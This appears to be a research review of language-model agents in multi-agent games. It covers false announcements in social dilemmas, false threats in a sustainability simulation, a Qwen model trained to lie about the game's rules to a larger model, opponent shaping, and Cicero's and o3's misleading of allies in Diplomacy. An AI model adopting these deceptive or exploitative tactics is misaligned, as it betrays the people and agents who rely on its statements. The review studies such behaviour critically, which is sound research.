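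Every model's rate of false announcements varied widely between games, so no model was simply honest or dishonest. The rates don't show whether these announcements helped or hurt anyone.

In the restaurant game, for example, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive meal adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do. Yet everyone ends up with 2 if all order the expensive meal, compared with 3 if all order the cheap one.

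GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements at similar rates, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and then defected by ordering expensive ones, for a payoff of 2. The Llama agents cooperated, ordering cheap meals after announcing expensive ones, and earned almost 3.

Neither group clearly gained from a false belief, so these announcements may not count as strategic deception. The GPT-5.2 agents earned exactly what they would have earned by ordering expensive meals without announcing anything. They also rated one another near the bottom of the trust scale, so few can have believed the announcements.

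Claude agents also announced cheap meals in the first round and ordered expensive ones. In the second round, they broke only 6% of their announcements, but their payoff stayed at about 2, so they were still ordering expensive meals and now usually announced them truthfully. GPT-5.2 defected constantly in this game, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros found a cooperative style in OpenAI's earlier models.

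### Whether the lies were planned, and whether they paid

In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the broken announcements followed a private plan to say one thing and do another. But in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 agents had planned only 4.5% of their broken announcements in this way. That game needs just one volunteer, so an agent that announces it will volunteer and then hears someone else offer no longer has a reason to volunteer. This change of mind counts as a broken announcement even if the announcement was sincere.

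The experimental design may have encouraged planned lies. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce, and it emphasises that the plan is private. This may suggest that the two answers can differ. The final decision prompt then includes the plan, which makes the agent more likely to follow it.

It is also unclear whether the written plans caused the choices, as Shi and colleagues themselves warn. Researchers could test this by replacing the plan and checking whether the action changes, as Fish and colleagues did with pricing agents. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models' explanations guided the moves, because the models couldn't simply have looked up the answers. This suggests that the models reasoned somehow, but it doesn't show that the written explanations were that reasoning.

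Agents gained more from breaking their announcements in mixed groups. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the restaurant game, its average payoff was 0.02, while theirs was 2.62. These averages are consistent with the Claude agents always ordering the expensive meal and Llama ordering the cheap one in about half the rounds. Each cheap order lowered Llama's payoff by 3.8 and raised each other agent's by 1.2. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, Llama averaged 0.82, which would fit it ordering the cheap meal in about a third of the rounds. Llama had ordered the cheap meal almost every time when playing with copies of itself, so it adapted to its new co-players, but not enough to protect itself.

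Shi and colleagues think Llama treated the others' announcements as promises, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk. This is plausible, but every condition included announcements, so the experiment cannot rule out that Llama tended to order cheaply whatever the others announced. That tendency would have lost it money in the same way. The result also depended on the mix of agents. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

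### False threats in a sustainability game

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) measured false declarations without asking agents for a private plan. Twenty agents based on GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours in a network, and consumed a shared biosphere. Everyone lost if the biosphere ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy could restore it. In some conditions, each agent could declare whom it would attack next turn.

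When the prompt contained no permission to lie, 44% of declarations didn't match the agent's next action. With explicit permission, the figure rose to 65%. In most of these mismatches, the agent either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only about 0.4% to 2% of all declarations.

These rates probably overstate lying, because any mismatch between an agent's declared target and its action counted as a lie. Agents declared their targets one turn ahead, then received new information about their neighbours' forces before acting. An agent that threatened a neighbour and then found that neighbour too strong to attack may just have changed its plan. The low rate of betrayal also depends on how often agents promised peace. The increase with permission is easier to interpret, since agents could change their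 plans in both conditions.

The study doesn't compare outcomes for agents that lied and agents that didn't, so it can't show whether agents benefited from lying. It does show that groups went extinct less often when agents could make declarations (7% of runs, compared with 40% when they couldn't). But in the runs with declarations, a smaller share of the agents survived on average (35% instead of 65%), and there were slightly more attacks.

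In runs with declarations, survival was higher when agents were allowed to lie. For example, when agents had no record of their neighbours' honesty, survival was 40% with lying allowed and 26% without. Adding such a record eliminated extinction but barely changed the overall rate of false declarations. There were few runs of each kind, so these differences are uncertain. Still, the agents responded to messages that were often false, unlike the self-interested agents in Cao and colleagues' negotiations, which learned to ignore each other's messages.

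### Simulated nuclear crises

In Payne (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, who could signal one intention and then act on another. The models sometimes sent misleading signals and wrote about what their opponents believed and would do next. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in almost every game, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give in.

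These results show that the models can produce detailed strategic reasoning, including plans to mislead, but they don't show how often an AI system would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The prompt asked each model to play a national leader in a confrontation, and history books, thrillers and strategic studies all contain leaders who threaten and escalate. A model may therefore escalate because that is a plausible way to continue the story. The populations the simulated leaders had to protect also existed only in the text.

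Even if the behaviour is role-play, it could still cause harm, since developers routinely assign roles to LLM agents in prompts. If an agent's output controlled real equipment, an attack would do the same damage whether the model had a goal of its own or was playing a character. But role-play limits what we can infer about other settings. GPT-4 cooperated in a one-off dilemma when the story was about friends, but it might have defected if the story had been about enemies. Researchers could test this by presenting the nuclear crisis as a dispute between two companies, with the same rules and payoffs.

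## Language models trained by playing one another

Researchers can also train a language model on its payoffs in a game with other learning agents. Naive learners with small networks usually end up defecting, but a language model might not if it has already learned from its training text to return favours and keep promises.

### Three dilemmas and four small models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which had between 4 and 8 billion weights. The models played three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

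- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. To make the game harder to recognise, the prompt left out its name and called the two moves A and B.
- **Split No-Comm.** The agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. Each states how many of each item it wants. If the demands add up to more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to them.
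- **Trust-and-Split.** The agents divide ten coins by the same rule, but first each privately receives rock, paper or scissors (never the same as the other). A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message before they make their demands, and both see the hands and demands before the next round.

The last game is a dilemma because the agent with the losing hand always gains by asking for more. If both agents demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5. If the loser asks for nothing, the winner gets 100 and the average is 50. Each agent wins about half the time, so over many rounds both earn much more if the loser always asks for nothing, even though the loser gives up 5 points each round by doing so.

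In the naive version of training, one model played both sides, and each side's reward was its own score. The algorithm played each deal several times and calculated each move's advantage, which is what the agent earned after the move minus the average from the other games. It then adjusted a small set of extra weights attached to the model to make moves with a positive advantage more likely.

Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all began with more than the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy play would before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to demand as much as possible of every item, including those worth more to the other agent. Habits learned from text therefore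 gave some models a better start, but training removed those habits.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. They probably had no reason to lie, since their co-player would demand everything whatever they said.

### A small model that learned to mislead a larger one

Messages mattered more when the co-player acted on them. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, again naively, to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI whose weights they froze. Qwen did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to earn more than GPT-OSS, and the gap kept growing.

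One of Qwen's tactics was to misstate the rules. When GPT-OSS held rock and Qwen held scissors, Qwen would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to Qwen and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. In one transcript, it used its private reasoning for arithmetic and never considered that Qwen might be lying.

The reward was the value of the coins, so training didn't reward deception directly, but lying spread because it increased the reward. These exchanges fit the behavioural definition of strategic deception, because GPT-OSS acted on a false claim and Qwen gained from it. But a greedy agent would also gain from a cooperative partner without lying, and the transcripts don't show how much of the gap came from the lies.

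The researchers found the same pattern against a frozen GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, although they could afford only one run. The run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees. Both frozen models used low reasoning effort, and longer reasoning might have exposed the false rule. Like KataGo, both stayed fixed while a much weaker model learned to play against them.

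### Advantage Alignment, term by term

To get cooperation without making agents easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment. LOLA is impractical for LLMs because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of weights. Advantage Alignment needs only the advantages, which the training program calculates anyway. In place of agent 1's ordinary advantage in round t, A₁(t), it uses

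A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

The bracket adds up agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting for more, so it measures how well the game has been going for agent 1. A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage in the current round, γ is the usual discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term. If β is zero, the method reduces to naive training.

The added term is positive when the bracket and A₂(t) have the same sign. Training therefore encourages agent 1 to help its co-player after rounds that went well for agent 1, and to hurt its co-player after rounds that went badly for agent 1.

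Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for the co-player, with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.5. A naive learner would learn to cooperate less, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If agent 1's advantage was +2 in the previous round and zero in all earlier ones, the bracket is 1.8 and the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43. The total is +1.43, so agent 1 learns to cooperate in this situation. If the previous round's advantage was −2 instead, the total is −3.43, and agent 1 learns to defect faster than a naive learner would.

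The formula comes from assuming that the co-player is more likely to choose actions with a higher long-run payoff, though it resembles a recipe for tit-for-tat. A round that went well for agent 1 usually means that the co-player cooperated. If the co-player then does well in later rounds, it gains more from having cooperated.

The method has two drawbacks. First, it needs the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards, during training, though not afterwards. These are available in self-play, but a competitor would be unlikely to share them. Second, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly. Piche and colleagues saw this happen when β was too large, so they used the smallest value that reliably led agents away from greedy play.

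### Results against partners and defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen-2.5-7B agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points per round with each other, where full cooperation earns 3. Against a player that always defects, they cooperated in the first round and then stopped. Over ten rounds, they therefore score one point less in total than they would by always defecting.

The table gives each agent's average reward per round in the other two games, with the first agent's listed first. In Split No-Comm, the researchers programmed the greedy and cooperative agents by hand. In Trust-and-Split, they produced the greedy agents by naive training and the cooperative ones by training on the sum of both agents' rewards.

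| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, the Advantage Alignment agents scored only slightly lower than they would have by being greedy themselves. They also exploited agents that cooperated unconditionally, so they had learned to cooperate with co-players that could retaliate rather than to care about the other agent's payoff.

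Prompting alone achieved less. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in the two bargaining games, even though the prompt defined cooperation and defection for each.

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained naive learners against them in Trust-and-Split, as they had done with GPT-OSS. The learners failed to exploit the frozen agents and learned to cooperate instead. This is a much harder test than playing against fixed defectors, but it includes only one kind of attacker.

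### Which parts of the method mattered

Two other changes could have contributed to the cooperation. The agents played half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. The algorithm also compared games that began with the same random deal, so that luck didn't look like good or bad play. Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained three agents for each version.

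| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing the same deals | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term was necessary in all three games. The buffer mattered in Split No-Comm but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split, where comparing the same deals was essential.

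The last row shows that playing against past versions wasn't enough by itself to produce cooperation. But those versions all came from the same greedy learner, so more varied co-players, like those Weis and colleagues used, might still lead LLMs to cooperate.

Training with Advantage Alignment was unreliable. In each of the bargaining games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. The failed runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training. This led to bad updates, and the models gradually stopped following the required format. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo3, so the method may still work with that model. For now, the evidence for cooperation comes entirely from Qwen-2.5, while the evidence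 that naive training leads to greed covers three model families.

### Steering what another model learns

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) examines how far one language model can influence another's training. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS, in which an agent learns by trial and error how its play affects a co-player's learning. Both agents used the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, and both updated their weights. The co-player, a naive learner, updated after every 20-round game. The shaper, trained with ShapeLLM, updated only after five games, using its total reward from all of them, so it could learn to accept a loss in one game if this changed how the co-player played in the next.

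Before each move, the shaper saw the last round and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far, including in earlier games. That count was its only information about how the co-player was changing. Each move was a single letter, and the agents couldn't talk.

The table gives average rewards per round after training. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

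| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, these scores mean that the shaper defected and its co-player cooperated in about 96% of rounds. Extortion can't explain this, because the co-player could have scored at least 1 point per round by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the co-player kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. By then, the co-player may have been defecting too rarely to learn that defection scored higher.

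An ordinary learner given a similar count of outcomes within each game didn't achieve this result, so the extra information wasn't enough by itself. Shapers also succeeded against co-players that began by cooperating only about a quarter of the time. However, results with the default settings varied widely, so Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's learning rate and other training settings for different games and co-players. An attacker would need similar opportunities to practise.

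The same method led to cooperation when cooperating was also best for the shaper. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled for the safer hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag. This required no change to the shaper's payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to double the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but then it cooperated while its co-player defected. Under the summed reward, the shaper earns 4 when exploited and only 2 when both defect, so it has little reason to retaliate. Doubling the reward for mutual cooperation worked better because the shaper still got nothing when it cooperated alone.

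This kind of influence requires a co-player that keeps updating its weights. Most LLM agents don't do this while in use, but Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that future models may learn from their interactions with other agents. Such a model could correct mistakes like the one GPT-OSS kept making, but a shaper could also steer what it learns.

### Self-play as training for reasoning

Other researchers train models in games mainly to improve their performance on different kinds of task. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three zero-sum games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a trading negotiation, and Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker. The models were rewarded only for the final result of each game. The researchers then tested them on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, none of which had appeared in this training.

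For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

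One side often has an advantage in a game, such as the first player in noughts and crosses, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that role in that game. The training depended on this adjustment, which matters less for ordinary reasoning tasks. Without it, the models' written reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

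In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game, Hanabi. They trained Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. The model also improved at harder games of the same types that it hadn't trained on, by 28.7% in a larger poker game and 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi.

They then placed copies of the model in two existing systems in which several LLM agents answer questions together. The model's average score rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in the system where agents debate, and from 79.1% to 82.2% in the one where they collaborate. Its score rose from 60.7% to 62.8% when it worked alone.

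The largest gains look less impressive when counted in questions. For example, a 10-point gain on a mathematics competition with 30 problems amounts to three more correct answers.

Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games improve debating and cooperative games improve collaboration. Their debate results fit this, because the models trained only on noughts and crosses or only on poker did better than the one trained only on Hanabi. But in the collaborative system, the poker and Hanabi models both averaged 81.5%. The model trained on all three games did best in both systems, so variety may matter more than matching the game to the task.

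### The dispute over why scores rise

Liu and colleagues think models learn general habits of reasoning from the games. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it. The models used similar methods in both settings as their scores rose, but these figures don't show that the methods caused the improvement.

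A different explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning can draw out abilities a model already has. Shao (2025) reports in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen models can make large gains on reasoning tests even when their rewards are random. The same rewards often don't help Llama and OLMo models. This is a problem for self-play research because much of it, including MARSHAL, relies on Qwen.

The results from SPIRAL fit both explanations to some extent. Octothinker, which is built on Llama, gained 8 points, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But the ordinary Llama model gained only 2, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained extensively on reasoning tasks, gained 1.4. The DeepSeek model's small gain could mean it had already learned what the games teach, or that it had fewer unused abilities to draw out.

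Liu and colleagues compared models trained against different opponents. A model that played against random moves received noisy rewards but didn't improve at reasoning. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. That model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, whereas a self-play model wins about half its games at every stage because its opponent improves too.

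This is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Rewards from games against a random player still depend partly on how well the model plays, so they aren't random in Shao's sense. A more direct test would keep the self-play games but assign the winner by coin toss. If scores on reasoning questions rose just as much, the content of the games couldn't be the cause.

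Yuan and colleagues also found that models trained against fixed opponents learned narrow skills. A model trained against an expert noughts-and-crosses player became better at that game than the self-play model, but worse at most others. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored exactly zero in all five other games. These zeros may mean that the model had stopped producing valid moves, which would be a simpler problem than poor strategy.

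These tests measure skill. They can't show whether a model that has trained on zero-sum games becomes less willing to cooperate when interests overlap.

### Games in which hiding the truth pays

In social deduction games, some players have a secret role and gain if the others fail to identify them. The rules reward concealment, so deception by these players is less surprising than in Trust-and-Split, where two honest agents could have done well.

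In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues trained language models in a game based on *Among Us*, in which crewmates must work out which player is the impostor. They trained crewmates to predict the impostor from the discussion, and rewarded them for messages that moved other crewmates' beliefs towards the correct answer. The agents learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. The added reward favoured informative messages over deceptive ones. It resembles the influence reward that Jaques and colleagues used, but agents earn it only when they make the listener's belief more accurate.

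Models can also acquire deceptive tactics in such games without changes to their weights. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them by discussion and voting. In 2023, Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues had frozen models play repeatedly, using advice drawn from a memory of earlier games. The strategies they observed included camouflage, in which a player hides its role. Nobody rewarded camouflage directly, but the prompt stated each model's role and how to win, and people have written a great deal about how to play Werewolf.

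The same year, Zelai Xu, who later worked on MARSHAL, and other colleagues built a system in which an LLM proposes several possible statements or actions and a separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses among them. Training therefore affects which lies the agent tells but doesn't change the LLM that writes them.

SPIRAL also offers some evidence on whether skill at deception transfers between games. In Truth and Deception, one of its test games, one player tries to persuade the other to accept a false statement. The base model won 49.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 84.0% after self-play on the three training games, none of which involves arguing about facts. A version with ordinary instruction tuning won 75.5%, so much of the improvement may come from handling conversation better. The figures also don't separate games in which the model had to deceive from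 those in which it had to detect deception.

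## Language-model agents and game-trained agents in the same games

LLM agents and game-trained agents are hard to compare across separate experiments, because the rules, opponents and information usually differ too. Bichler and colleagues avoided this problem by having both kinds of agent sell in the same market. Other direct comparisons come from board games and simulated worlds, and one program, Cicero, combined the two approaches.

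### How Cicero played Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for supply centres on a map. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's. Before each turn, the players negotiate non-binding agreements privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that an algorithm trained by self-play alone achieved superhuman results in a two-player version of the game but performed poorly in games with several people, even without messages. With two players there are no allies to win over, and an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. With seven, an agent trained by self-play learns which moves its copies will support and which they will punish. People may have other expectations, and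 if they read one of its ordinary moves as a betrayal, they can unite against it.

Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues built at Meta, therefore stayed close to human play. Its planner started from an imitation policy τ, which predicted what a person would do given the board and the conversation so far. It then assumed that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

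where uᵢ is the player's expected value, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and D measures how far πᵢ is from human play. If the others' policies stay fixed, the best πᵢ gives each action a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) exp[Q(a)/λ], where Q(a) is the action's expected value.

Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With the penalty weight λ at 1, the planner predicts B 22% of the time, which is almost the human rate. It predicts B 40% of the time with λ at 0.1, and 97% with λ at 0.02. The planner learned the values of positions through self-play under the same kind of penalty, so those values also reflect play against fairly human-like opponents.

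The messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by later standards, which the researchers trained further on 12.9 million messages from human games. They labelled each message with the moves it implied, so that the model learned to write messages that fitted a given set of moves. During a game, the planner gave the model Cicero's intended move and a move for the other player to make. It chose the latter by finding the best move for Cicero among those the other player was likely to accept.

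Several filters then checked each message. Some checked for nonsense or contradictions with the plan. Another predicted how all the players would act after reading the message, and blocked it if it made Cicero's planned move less valuable. This stopped Cicero from telling a neighbour about an attack in advance, for example.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI agent, and no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed.

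### How much the conversation contributed

These results don't show whether Cicero won through negotiation or through better moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in two ways. The first used 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages from old games, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of one planner can already predict each other fairly well, so this test may understate the value of talking to people.

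They then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. With each of the seven powers, it also finished with more supply centres on average than humans did.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded every player's planned moves before negotiation began. They counted an attempt as successful if the other player then made a suggested move they hadn't planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. This is good evidence that Cicero's advantage lay mainly in planning. However, the people knew that AI agents were playing and became fairly good at identifying them, which may have made them less willing to take Cicero's suggestions than the unsuspecting league players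 had been.

### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in their survey *AI deception* (2024). In one example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England to defend it if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception.

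The exchange fits the behavioural definition, because Cicero stood to gain from England's false belief. Whether it was premeditated depends on how the program worked, and there are at least three ways it could have produced false promises without a long-term plan to betray anyone:

- Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. A promise could match the plan when Cicero made it and be out of date by the time it moved.
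- Only the moves for the current turn came from the planner. For later turns, the language model received moves from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year wasn't tied to anything Cicero had decided to do.
- When choosing its own move, Cicero set λ to only 0.003. A move that people in its position would make 1% of the time could replace one they would make 50% of the time if it was worth just 0.012 more. An agreement made the agreed move look more human, but it took only a small gain to outweigh that.

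Cicero also didn't calculate how a broken promise would affect its relationships later in the game. This is evidence against long-range scheming, but not against deception within a turn. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the conversation that player had seen, and it filtered messages by their expected effect on everyone's moves. This is much closer to acting on a co-player's beliefs than anything DeepNash or the negotiation agent of Lewis and colleagues is known to have done.

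Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated how often players broke promises by using software to compare promised moves with actual moves. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than its human opponents. But only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the software could detect only promises about specific moves, so it would miss a false offer of alliance and might miss the promise to defend England.

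The players thought Cicero lied more than people did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. By their own labels, about 5% of the players' messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2% of those to humans. Cicero may well have been "largely honest" compared with human Diplomacy players, but Park and colleagues' examples show that this doesn't mean it could be trusted.

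### Diplomacy without a special planner

Since then, general language models have learned enough from text to play the whole game without being trained on it. In 2025, Duffy and colleagues released software that describes the board in words so that any language model can negotiate and give orders. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete games, though larger models played better. In their public matches, OpenAI's o3 won most often and regularly misled its allies. Claude Opus 4 tended not to lie, and o3 drew it into a coalition by promising a shared victory that the rules didn't allow.

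These matches rank language models against each other, and neither Cicero nor human players took part. In at least one direct comparison, the developers of Richelieu, a 2024 agent that combines a general language model with memory and self-play, reported that it did better than Cicero. Those games involved only programs, and Cicero was built around predicting people, so the result doesn't show which agent would do better with human allies.

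### Guessing a co-player's strategy in words

In simulated worlds, LLM agents have faced the same unfamiliar partners as game-trained ones. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, tested an agent based on GPT-4 in four worlds from Melting Pot, the suite that places agents among co-players they haven't trained with. The agent writes down guesses about a co-player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each guess to predict what the co-player will do next. Each guess has a score V, which changes after every prediction:

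V ← V + 0.3(r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess scores above 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single wrong prediction always brings the score back below 0.7, so the agent can notice quickly when a co-player changes its strategy.

The table shows scores averaged over all test scenarios in each world. OPRE is a more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO and learns a set of responses to different kinds of co-player.

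| World | Hypothetical Minds | Best other LLM agent | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, two players | 44.9 | 16.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, eight players | 14.3 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cooking with a partner | 518 | 384 | 110 | 40 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 40.8 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

In the first two worlds, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors before they confront each other. The game-trained agents scored close to zero, the amount that equilibrium play guarantees, even against opponents who always played rock. Hypothetical Minds gave up that guarantee to exploit predictable opponents, which usually raised its score. But in one of the eight-player scenarios, a minority of the opponents played the move that beats its best response, and one very bad episode pulled its average below zero. None of its opponents had trained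 specifically to beat it, so its exploitability is unknown.

In the cooking world, the PPO agent did moderately well with a skilled partner but scored zero with one who didn't help. It had trained with copies of itself and learned to do only part of the work. Hypothetical Minds scored 427 with the same unhelpful partner.

Hypothetical Minds lost to OPRE in the prisoner's dilemma, where it scored higher in only two of the ten scenarios. One was against tit-for-tat, and the other was against a player that defects until its co-player has punished it and then switches to tit-for-tat. Hypothetical Minds defected against this second player first and then began to cooperate, which drew the player into steady cooperation. But OPRE earned more against players that always cooperated (102.5 to 78.7) or always defected (34.5 to 21.9). Guessing the strategy of such players brings little advantage, because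 defection is the best reply to both. Cross and colleagues think OPRE collected resources faster, while GPT-4 often walked across the map for something it could have found nearby.

The LLM agents and game-trained agents didn't compete on equal terms. The LLM agents received a written map, the rules of the game and a ready-made path-finding program, whereas the game-trained agents had to learn how to move and what was worth collecting, some of them over more than a billion training steps. Cross and colleagues also took OPRE's scores from an earlier publication rather than running it themselves, and each LLM agent played only five episodes per scenario. The comparison with other LLM agents is fairer because those agents used the same maps and path-finding program. It supports the idea that testing guesses helps, at least against opponents with a definite strategy to discover.

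Purely cooperative games provide similar evidence. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) reports that Agashe and colleagues found that LLM agents with suitable tools could outperform multi-agent reinforcement learning at coordination. They added that the models still had a lot of room to improve at reasoning about what a partner knows and intends.

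### Chess and poker

Most public game contests for LLMs match them against other LLMs, so winning is weak evidence of how close a model is to specialised programs, which have been far better than people at chess for decades. Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, opened with a chess tournament between eight general models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final, while Kimi K2 went out in the first round because it kept attempting illegal moves. In February 2026, Google added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf, again with language models playing each other.

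A few studies judge language models against specialised game-playing programs. *LLM Chess* (2025) rated the stronger models by having them play a chess engine set to different levels of skill. Many leading models of the time struggled to finish games or win consistently. *PokerBench* (2025) compared models' decisions in 11,000 poker situations with near-optimal play, and all the models fell short. Hao and colleagues cite GameBench, an earlier set of nine games in which GPT-4 couldn't match people. These results are for particular models that had no special training in the games, and newer models may do much better.

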